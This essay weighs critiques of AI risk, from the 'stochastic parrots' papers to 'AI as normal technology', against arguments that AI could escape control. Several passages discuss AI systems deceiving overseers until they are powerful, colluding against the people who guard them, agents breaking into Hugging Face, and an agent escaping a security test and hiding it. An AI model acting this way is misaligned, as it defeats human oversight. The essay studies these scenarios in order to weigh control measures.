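A year later Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models can be too big. Most of their answer concerns environmental harm, expense and data. They cite an estimate that one training procedure, which included an automated search for a good design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They ask whether people in the Maldives should suffer the environmental harm caused by English models when nobody builds similar ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

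Bender and colleagues also argue that a huge collection of web text isn't a fair sample of humanity. GPT-2's data came from pages linked on Reddit, and 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another dataset discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues think this probably removed writing from LGBTQ communities along with the pornography. They recommend that developers collect only as much data as they can document.

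"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" explains its parrot comparison in less than a page. When people talk or read a stranger's words, they form a picture of the other person's beliefs and intentions. Bender and colleagues say a language model has no such intentions, so any coherence in its text comes from the reader. They describe the model as "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, and call it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

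They then describe the harm this can do. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary supporters. In such cases, readers assume that a person meant the words and is accountable for them. They end by warning that applications that convincingly mimic humans carry a "risk of extreme harms", so it is odd to cite the paper for the view that language models are too feeble to worry about.

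The university's announcement, UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021), also emphasized environmental and social risks. Bender (2025) did the same in a slide summarizing the paper, mentioning the environment, money, datasets and the reproduction of oppression before misleading text.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who call language models stochastic parrots may mean that training on text alone can't produce meaning, that language models can do little, or that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Bender has made versions of all three claims, but in different places.

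Both papers make the claim about text. The claim that language models can do little appears in her later talks. In slides for a children's hospital in Toronto, Bender (2023) wrote that there are "almost no appropriate use cases for this technology". A use can be inappropriate because a tool is biased or nobody is responsible for its mistakes, so this doesn't have to mean that the technology fails. She went further in a November 2024 lecture. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball.

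This can't be literally true, because newer models get more questions right than older ones, which wouldn't happen if correct answers came by chance. She may have meant that nothing in the model is directed at truth, so it answers correctly only when a plausible answer happens to be true. That is a reasonable description of a system that has only learned to predict text, but it fits poorly when developers have also trained the system on whether its code works.

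Bender made the claim about distraction in articles and interviews listed in her *Media*. In August 2023, she and the sociologist Alex Hanna published "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype" in *Scientific American*. Two weeks later, the Dutch newspaper NRC ran an interview under a headline in which she describes the apocalyptic visions as marketing. Bender and Hanna developed their case against AI hype in *The AI Con* (2025). Timnit Gebru, who wrote the parrots paper with Bender, has moved toward the same view. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, introduces an interview with her by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a scheme to seize resources and power.

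The present harms are real. *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, mentions workers whom companies exploited to filter hateful content. But a warning about extinction is a distraction from them only if extinction is very unlikely or the warning does nothing to prevent it. The claim about distraction therefore can't show that the risk is low, because it already assumes something like that.

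The three claims can be mistaken for a single argument that language models understand nothing, so they can't do much, so they can't be dangerous, so talk of danger is a distraction. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doesn't support the middle steps. In its examples, models are dangerous because they can imitate people so well without meaning anything.

### Does the criticism hit the paper?

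Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls the parrot argument either irrelevant or wrong. Gyges allows that the most charitable reading covers only systems trained on text alone, but says that people never use the argument so narrowly. Even on that reading, the argument no longer applies to the leading models. Since GPT-4 in 2023, companies have trained these models on images as well as text, and on whether code passes its tests, whether software accepts a proof and whether people like the answers. Much of this counts as grounding by Bender and Koller's own standard. This is the essay's best point, and it applies to their paper as well as to the slogan.

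Some of Gyges's criticisms overlook what Bender and Koller wrote. Gyges writes that both papers treated text-only models as the whole frontier of the field, but Bender and Koller discuss training on photographs and call such research exciting. Gyges also says a real octopus would fail because it isn't clever enough and doesn't live long enough, whereas a much smarter one that lived for a million years and read every text message ever sent would understand the language. Bender and Koller had already stipulated that their octopus was hyper-intelligent and could listen for as long as it liked.

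Gyges mainly changes what the octopus reads. Two castaways would rarely explain what a bear is, but the world's writing describes bears in many ways, along with sticks, weapons and people who escaped bear attacks. Bender and Koller argue that the amount of text makes no difference. They say less about its variety, and much of their story's force comes from how little the octopus has to read.

There is also evidence that more can be learned from text than they expected. Gyges describes an early GPT-4, supposedly trained only on text, that was asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and resting the laptop on top. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had probably also been trained on people's ratings of its answers, which goes beyond predicting text. Gyges also cites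 a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, which found that models trained on text and models trained on images develop increasingly similar internal representations as they grow. That would be surprising if text contained only surface patterns.

Gyges then calls the argument circular, because Bender and Koller define meaning as something that text can't contain and conclude that a system can't learn it from text. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it doesn't apply to their prediction, which Gyges has just argued is false. Bender and Koller admit that if a system trained only on text learned to translate as well as systems trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they could explain away every success like this, their prediction would be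 as untestable as their definition.

Gyges spends the rest of the essay arguing against the claim that language models can do little. Students can cheat with them only because they often work. Gyges says the Chinese government uses them to surveil ethnic minorities, which is also possible only because they often work. Someone who insists that the technology is useless will have trouble opposing such uses. This is a good reply to the Magic 8 ball comparison, but hardly to the parrots paper, which itself warned about essay-writing services.

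### Seven parrots and a missing octopus

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a LessWrong post, takes more care to find out what people mean by "stochastic parrot". It separates seven versions and judges each one.

| Version | What language models supposedly lack | The post's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | Anything beyond statistics about which words follow which | Refuted |
| Unreasoning | The internal processes that make up reasoning | Increasingly hard to defend |
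| Optimization-artifact | Skill that holds up in unfamiliar conditions | Very ill or dying |
| Frozen knowledge | The ability to revise beliefs | Fails now, if it didn't at first |
| Social-normative | The standing to answer for what they say | Alive, but about status and not ability |
| Teleological | Goals | Dead as a claim about evidence |
| Spiritual | Consciousness or a soul | Beyond the reach of evidence |

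The quarrel continues because people with incompatible views can all repeat the phrase, and someone who loses an argument about one version on the list can move to another without noticing.

But a commenter pointed out that the list leaves out the connection between words and things in the world, which is the subject of the octopus thought experiment. The post mentions Bender and Koller's argument in a footnote and doesn't evaluate it as a separate version. The commenter also denied that the "Stochastic Parrots" paper treats language models as simple word statistics. The paper supports this, since it describes the move from older models to modern ones as a series of big steps, but its phrase "haphazardly stitching together" does suggest the cruder reading.

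The post also discusses a 2026 restatement by Margaret Mitchell, another author of the parrots paper (not the Melanie Mitchell who debated alongside LeCun). She distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems built around them and says the systems are not stochastic parrots. She also defends the phrase as protection against the tendency to treat AI as human. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* agrees that this tendency is a problem but doubts that the phrase was originally about it. Mitchell has the better case here, because the parrots paper introduces the parrot in a passage headed "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder" and warns in its introduction that people see meaning where there is none.

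Mitchell's distinction is also close to a faithful reconstruction, because the paper defines a language model as a system trained to predict text. But under that definition, the phrase no longer describes most of the products people call parrots. Bender seems less willing to accept that limit. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, *The AI Con* dismisses language models as "souped-up autocomplete" and holds that it is confused to apply words like "understanding" and "belief" to such systems at all.

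Bender returned to the phrase "stochastic parrots" again in 2026, in a post, "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", and in a June interview with IEEE Spectrum, "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight". By October, even a friendly reader, Salvaggio (2026), was unsure what the phrase meant. He went through the parrot passage sentence by sentence and decided it meant systems that produce fluent text "with no informed intention and operate without accountability", but admitted that this was probably not quite the original claim.

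Salvaggio defends the paper but also accepts some criticism of it. The paper says that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and he replies that much of the internet is people doing that. He thinks the data preserve the form of such exchanges but not the intent behind them, and writes that "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". He is least convinced by the claim that a model's text isn't based on any picture of the reader's mind, because companies use people's ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader.

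### A version for today's models

The argument is stronger if meaning is a matter of degree. Bender and Koller come close to saying this when they write that a system can learn meaning to the extent that its data contain it.

1. A system's words are reliably connected to the world only where something other than text has checked them during training.
2. Training on text makes the system sound fluent on every subject, including those where nothing has checked it.
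3. Readers judge by fluency and supply the missing meaning themselves.
4. So they will trust the system too much wherever the checks were weak, and often nobody will be answerable for the result.

The third line and the point about accountability come from the parrots paper. The first line is a repair, because it replaces "cannot learn meaning" with a claim about where models will be reliable. If *The AI Con* reflects Bender's current view, she would probably reject the repair, so presenting it as hers would create what Aikin and Casey call an iron man.

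This version handles models trained on images well. Bender and Koller imagined a system that had seen many photographs and a lot of text with no connection between them, and said it could not count the jumping dogs in a picture. Captions supply that connection. A model that learns by acting gets something similar, since an agent that runs a program can see the result, which the imaginary reader of Java could not. Salvaggio doesn't think looking things up changes much. If a chatbot checks a timetable to see whether a train has left, he says, it has only received more text. But the tests that Bender and Koller accept as partial grounding are also text, so his standard is stricter than theirs.

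Human feedback is a weaker check because raters reward what convinces them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that became more persuasive but no more accurate. The repaired argument predicts this, and in a way so does "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which warns that readers can mistake fluency for knowledge.

Mathematics is the hardest test for the original argument. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* recalls that Bender and Koller thought no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". The AI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem can't have stitched the solution together haphazardly from existing text, because the solution wasn't there. This refutes the claim that language models can do little. It is weaker evidence against the repaired version, because mathematical work is among the easiest to check, and Gyges lists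 automated theorem provers among the tools that developers train models against.

The repaired version would be doubtful if models did equally well on subjects where they had only text to learn from. The stacked-eggs example and the study by Huh and colleagues suggest that models can make some progress from text alone. The word "only" in the first line is therefore probably too strong, though models may still be most reliable where the checks are best.

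### Danger without meaning

Carlsmith's premises and Bengio and colleagues' account of loss of control concern what an AI system can do, and neither includes a claim about communicative intent. Both could therefore be true even if Bender is completely right that language models mean nothing by what they write. A chess program means nothing by its moves, yet it beats the best human players. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through message boards and got into the company's computers, whether or not they meant anything by their messages.

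A small change to the octopus story shows why. Suppose O notices that some messages keep A chatting while others send her to inspect the cable, and it learns to send only the first kind. O could manipulate A for years without knowing what a coconut is. Bender and Koller might say that O has learned something about the effects of its words and is no longer working from form alone. Their argument would then no longer apply to O, but A is in the same danger whichever description is correct.

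Margaret Mitchell's work shows that the two worries are compatible. She helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots", and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that in 2025 she and her coauthors argued against building autonomous agents for safety reasons.

Another of Bender's arguments is aimed more directly at the idea of superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She argues that programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess and translate are separate systems, and that putting them under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. This is a good reason not to treat a success in protein research as evidence about chatbots. It works less well against language models, since a single model can now translate, write software and do mathematics. The risk argument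 can also be stated without the term "AI". All its premises would remain if it referred instead to software that plans and outdoes people at research, strategy and persuasion.

The repaired argument is more relevant to the risk. If AI is reliable mainly where it gets quick and accurate feedback, it may be poor at some of what a takeover would require. Nobody can practice running a country against its will a million times and check the results. Like the repaired version of Pinker's argument, this one is weakest on hacking and persuasion, where feedback is quick. Believers in the risk argument and skeptics disagree about how well skills learned from fast feedback carry over to tasks where feedback is slow, and both would have to defend their answer.

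Bender's warning about readers also affects what should count as evidence of an AI's goals. If a chatbot writes that it is afraid of being switched off, it may be imitating the many people and fictional robots who have expressed that fear, and the reader may be inferring a fear that isn't there. This is a reason to give little weight to what models write about themselves, but not to discount what agents do, such as breaking out of a security test and trying to hide it.

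## Narayanan and Kapoor on AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have written more about the risk argument than LeCun or Bender, and they say plainly which parts of it they reject. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they set out to state a worldview, not to answer every objection to it. The essay happened to come out two weeks after "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander helped write in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans, and readers have compared the two ever since.

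*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) reduces the thesis to the causal claim that many steps lie between an increase in AI's abilities and an effect on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so people get many chances to steer its effects. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

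Narayanan and Kapoor draw conclusions about the economy and about safety. Both depend on the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, but the arguments are otherwise largely different. They say a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in May 2026. He called their essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI, and agreed that jobs would change slowly. But he was much more worried than they are about AI's help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026).

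### Why the economic effects would be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which an idea changes the economy into four stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples below come from slides Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models | Computing costs, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
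| Products | An AI code editor | Developers need to learn from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software personalized to an extreme degree | Organizations and laws have to change |

Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with a motor, but a lot once they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

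Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on products. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from using it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still found people adopting it "in the most normal way imaginable."

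Alexander disagrees in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply he wrote for the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". He argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, determine how quickly AI is adopted. He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they did so mostly without their institutions' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two surveys can't settle the disagreement because they asked about different things and are now old.

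Alexander's other objection, which matters more for the risk argument, is that the users who count in "AI 2027" are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products, so they don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. Ajeya Cotra made a similar point to Narayanan in a 2025 conversation (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). She said he was thinking about how long AI would take to replace the last worker, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear.

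Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In their reply to Thompson, they note that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organizations to adopt it. The same goes for an AI system that escapes from the company that built it. Slow diffusion is a good reason to doubt that most office jobs will vanish in a few years, but it is weak evidence that AI can't take control from humanity, so that claim has to rest on the argument about safety.

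### Control without solved alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but their tools have made them far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They see the danger as more capable systems gaining more power and people then losing control of them. Many people who worry about AI doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep it from gaining dangerous power.

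A faithful reconstruction might look like this:

1. An AI system can endanger humanity only if it gains a great deal of power.
2. It gains power when people give it important work, and they will do this only after it has behaved well in less important work.
3. People can restrict and monitor what it does even if they are unsure of its goals.
4. People who use AI will stay about as capable as AI on its own, so they can go on doing this.
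5. People can therefore keep control without first solving alignment.

For the third line, they borrow methods from older fields. The rule of least privilege, from computer security, gives each program access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a machine when it crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make an agent's actions reversible. Simple, reliable AI systems can also oversee more capable ones. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor still described such defenses as ordinary policymaking that governments had neglected.

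Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the second line with a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They call such deception an engineering problem, though an important one, because developers can look inside the system and use other AI to detect it.

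Alexander doubts that companies are this careful. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. This is a good counterexample to the idea that bad behavior leads to immediate shutdown and redesign, although a chatbot that insults people is very different from one that runs a power grid.

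The break-in at Hugging Face exposes a different weakness in the second line. The agents got into the company's computers without being given access. Narayanan had told Cotra a year earlier that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. The attack fits his advice better than it fits the picture of a system that earns power one job at a time. But if systems can take power that nobody gave them, safety depends entirely on the defenses outside them.

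Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Cotra replied that the defenders' AI might be misaligned too, and that such systems might work together against people. In the worst ending of "AI 2027", American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in large numbers, but they were all working on the attack, and none was supposed to be guarding against the others.

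The argument needs the further premise that people have at least some AI systems they can trust to watch the rest. That requires some success with alignment, though much less than perfectly aligning the most powerful system would. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept this premise, since Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call alignment one part of a broad set of defenses. With the premise added, the argument is easier to defend, but it no longer shows that people can do without alignment.

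Alexander's most memorable objection is to the fourth line. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into two groups, Mossad (the Israeli intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password will keep out everyone else, but nothing will keep out Mossad. Alexander thinks a hostile superintelligence would be like Mossad, so people had better make sure that a superintelligence doesn't want to attack them. The comparison fails if people with AI can match any AI acting alone, because the joke depends on the defenders being much weaker than Mossad. Whether they can match it is probably the main crux in the dispute over safety.

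### What readers get wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor spend much of their guide correcting misreadings, including the idea that "normal" means minor or predictable. They point out that cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and they expect the same of AI. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought it wouldn't convey their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception. Readers are not entirely to blame for misunderstanding the title, because it needs so much explanation.

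It is also a mistake to treat a disappointing model as evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, because they predict slow effects *even if* capabilities keep advancing quickly. For the same reason, they write, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't count against it. They called it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it underwhelming.

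They also reject the label of AI skeptics, and say in the guide that they expect AI to affect work about as much as the more aggressive economists do. Committed critics of AI don't necessarily want them as allies either. Watters (2026) attacked the "normal technology" label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, part of a lecture series on critical perspectives on AI in education.

Even favorable summaries of the essay can leave out details. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend work they like, summarizes it as arguing that new AI safety laws would be premature. Narayanan and Kapoor do oppose laws that would keep powerful AI in a few hands, but they support whistleblower protections, mandatory accident reports and transparency rules for developers, all of which a legislature could pass now.

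Some readers look for a compromise between the essay and "AI 2027". Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a mixture may contradict itself, because the two works give different accounts of how technology changes society. They conclude that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

### Does Alexander talk past them?

The guide's complaint that Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us" is based largely on one example. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting political events. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They wrote that people are already close to the "irreducible error" in both areas, meaning the error that no amount of skill can remove.

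The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has probability *p*, and a forecaster says *q*. The average score is then *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Nobody can reduce the first term. If *p* is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60 percent scores 0.22. If the best human teams are usually that close, even a perfect AI could beat them only slightly.

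The guide quotes a paragraph in which Alexander answers with an argument from evolution. He says humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to think they achieved it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they had already rejected this idea of ability in a whole section, "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology". They ask whether Alexander thinks they expect a time traveler from the savanna to predict elections.

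This is a fair answer to that paragraph, but the paragraph comes at the end of Alexander's argument, and most of what precedes it isn't about biology. He first points out that the best person in a city usually beats the best person in a village, and that better tools raise even the best performance. He then turns to forecasting. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the research that identified superforecasters, and around 2015 the website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Alexander says someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the limit. The guide presents the savanna argument as the substance of his reply, which comes close to attacking a weak man, although it does mention that he stresses how human performance changes.

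Narayanan and Kapoor rightly say that this last point is central to their view. Every advance on Alexander's list came from people with better methods and tools, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor say human ability grows. The same history makes it harder to believe that forecasters have now reached the limit, since each earlier generation would have been wrong to think so. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that the limit moves when better data become available. That is true, but it doesn't show that people are close to the limit today.

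Alexander missed that Narayanan and Kapoor were asking whether AI could forecast much better than people who also use AI. He asked instead whether anything could forecast much better than today's best people. On the narrower question, he was more generous than the guide suggests. He agreed that they had chosen their example well and conceded in a footnote that the limit of forecasting could be exactly where people are now.

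Elsewhere he does caricature them. He asks how Grok's behavior fits a world where "everyone is so scared of small inaccuracies" that technology takes decades to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor used fear of mistakes to explain slow adoption in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. For everything else, they relied mainly on the time it takes to change habits and organizations, as with the electric factories.

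The guide says that Alexander treats recursive self-improvement as a crux when it isn't one for Narayanan and Kapoor. But he had already noticed this, calling it the key disagreement and "something of a sideshow" in their essay. He lacked their reason, which is that better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the system. They admit they should have stated this reason more clearly.

So the complaint is right about the savanna and about who is competing with whom, but "mostly" is too strong. Some of Alexander's objections engage directly with Narayanan and Kapoor. For example, he says teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may need decades of practice only because today's AI learns inefficiently from each mile. Narayanan had made a similar point to Cotra, saying it would count strongly against his speed limit if AI could apply what it learned from games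 to open-ended tasks in the real world. The two sides share a crux here, although neither pointed it out.

### People with AI against AI alone

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) repeats several of Alexander's points but adds a better objection, which he missed, to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with people. It grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but objects to their claim that AI can't usefully be called smarter than people who have AI to help them. When the comparison is with a person plus AI, every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person, so the claim is true by construction and would stay true even if the person contributed nothing.

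Chess shows how this can happen. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people team up with computers, and for years he argued that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to the essay, the human partner had become useless by around 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor already treat chess as an exception, saying that computers win at it because of speed, which matters in only a few real tasks. The critic replies that speed doesn't explain AI's success at predicting protein shapes or proving new theorems. This weakens their explanation. It doesn't quite refute their prediction, which allowed for a few such tasks, but the exceptions are becoming harder to dismiss.

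The objection also suggests a fairer test: researchers could compare AI working alone with the same AI working with trained people. If the people improve the results, Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about human ability that doesn't depend on definitions. If they add nothing, or make the results worse, the ability credited to "people with AI" is just the AI's. The test also matters for safety, since people who can't improve on an AI's decisions will struggle to tell which ones to overrule.

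Other parts of the critique are weaker. One objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is normal because they expect its effects to arrive gradually, when a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. The point about slow transformations is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor want people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they say in the guide that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

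theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually do everything a human can do, but better. Anyone who believes this will find it almost tautological that no jobs will be left, and anyone who doesn't will find the opposite almost tautological. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that human labor need not become superfluous even if AI one day automates every task people do now, because people would move to new tasks, including the control of AI. theahura's answer is that AI could manage other AI too. That is a better summary of the disagreement, because it concerns who will be in control as well as what AI can do.

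### The workshop that failed to find a disagreement

In July 2025 Kapoor spent two days with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini at a workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future that events would soon settle, and were all surprised to find none.

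Carlini then drafted a summary of what the two sides had in common, based on this and other conversations. Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, but not Alexander, rewrote it several times until they all agreed that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published the result as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025. This is stronger evidence of mutual understanding than any of the replies and counter-replies, because each side approved the description of its own view.

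Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. Before strong AGI, they agreed, AI would be a normal technology. If companies developed and deployed it within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all". They also thought that:

- AI might match or beat experts on all the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028;
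- AI might still fail at ordinary errands in 2029, such as reliably booking a flight;
- strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and early that year AI would still be unable to discover new science independently;
- nobody had solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it away from critical systems;
- a secret, rapid increase in AI's abilities would be dangerous.

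Several large disagreements remained. The "AI 2027" group expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to hold it back. They don't think anyone can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because a system would have to learn from long contact with the world. They also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The "AI 2027" group thinks that control without alignment will work only for weak systems.

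If both sides expect the same things until about 2029, ordinary progress before then can't show which of them is right, and a shared prediction that fails counts against both.

### What happened in 2026

**Forecasting.** Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says events are already falsifying this prediction, but the figures don't support that yet. When the paper appeared, language models had already overtaken the median member of the public in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute, but superforecasters were still about 20 percent better than the models. The institute's latest projection had AI catching up with superforecasters by the middle of 2027. Even a tie would be consistent with the prediction, though the trend makes a clear win for AI much more plausible than it was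 in 2025.

**Persuasion.** The critic cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-on-one debates. This shows that AI can be very good at changing opinions, but the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests in which people lose nothing by being persuaded. The critic also mentions people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are serious and suggest that AI may influence people in ways that harm them, but they can't show whether AI does so more effectively than a trained human manipulator, because they don't compare the two.

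**New science.** The shared prediction about science has held up worst. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and another has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If mathematics counts as science, AI has done what both sides thought it wouldn't be able to do by early 2029, and did it more than two years before then. People chose the problems, but a mathematician who solves a problem somebody else posed has still discovered something. Science could be taken to mean experiments, but the statement didn't exclude mathematics. The "AI 2027" side agreed to this part "only barely", so the failure is a little more embarrassing for Narayanan and Kapoor.

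The statement also said that AI wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 (*Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*). They found good reasons for doubt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. Even so, they wrote that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work alone, or nearly alone, on certain tasks for very long periods. They deserve credit for saying so, because it contradicts part of the statement they had signed six months earlier.

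The prediction about benchmarks has done better, since many of the tests that were hard in 2025 are now largely solved.

**AI research.** In a footnote in the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *Should we pace AI self improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar period of five to seven days. The article also reports that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, used a simple model to estimate that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

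Two researchers are a very small comparison group, and extending past trends can miss whatever interrupts them. More importantly, the part of a job that remains slow limits how much automating the rest can speed it up. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. The joint statement predicted this kind of limit for the period before strong AGI, so a moderate acceleration fits both views. Research that kept accelerating after people had stopped contributing would fit only "AI 2027".

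### Can anyone refute it?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological" and should see it as a very weak claim. Hardly anyone denies that an invention affects society only when people use it. They state the thesis anyway because people who expect superintelligence reject it, and because contradictory worldviews can each seem obvious to their own supporters.

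This makes the thesis sound less contestable than it is. The claim that capability, deployment and social effects differ may be close to a tautology. But the thesis also includes two predictions: that obstacles outside AI will keep its effects gradual, even if AI improves itself, and that people can keep control without solving alignment. A reader who accepts the distinction still needs a reason to accept the predictions.

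Asked how anyone could test such a broad view, Narayanan told Cotra that precise yes-or-no questions are too narrow. He would rather collect many indicators and have people judge which worldview fits them best. This is reasonable, since no single event would settle a dispute about causes. It also leaves room for each side to judge in its own favor, so it helps that Cotra suggested some specific evidence and he agreed that it would count against his view:

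- agents that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if they are still slow and expensive;
- skills that carry over from games and simulations to messy real tasks;
- AI companies that let AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

He called the last of these "really strong evidence" that would change his views substantially. Having AI write most of a company's code is a step in that direction, but engineers can do that and still make the decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell how far companies have gone, which is one reason Narayanan and Cotra both want companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally.

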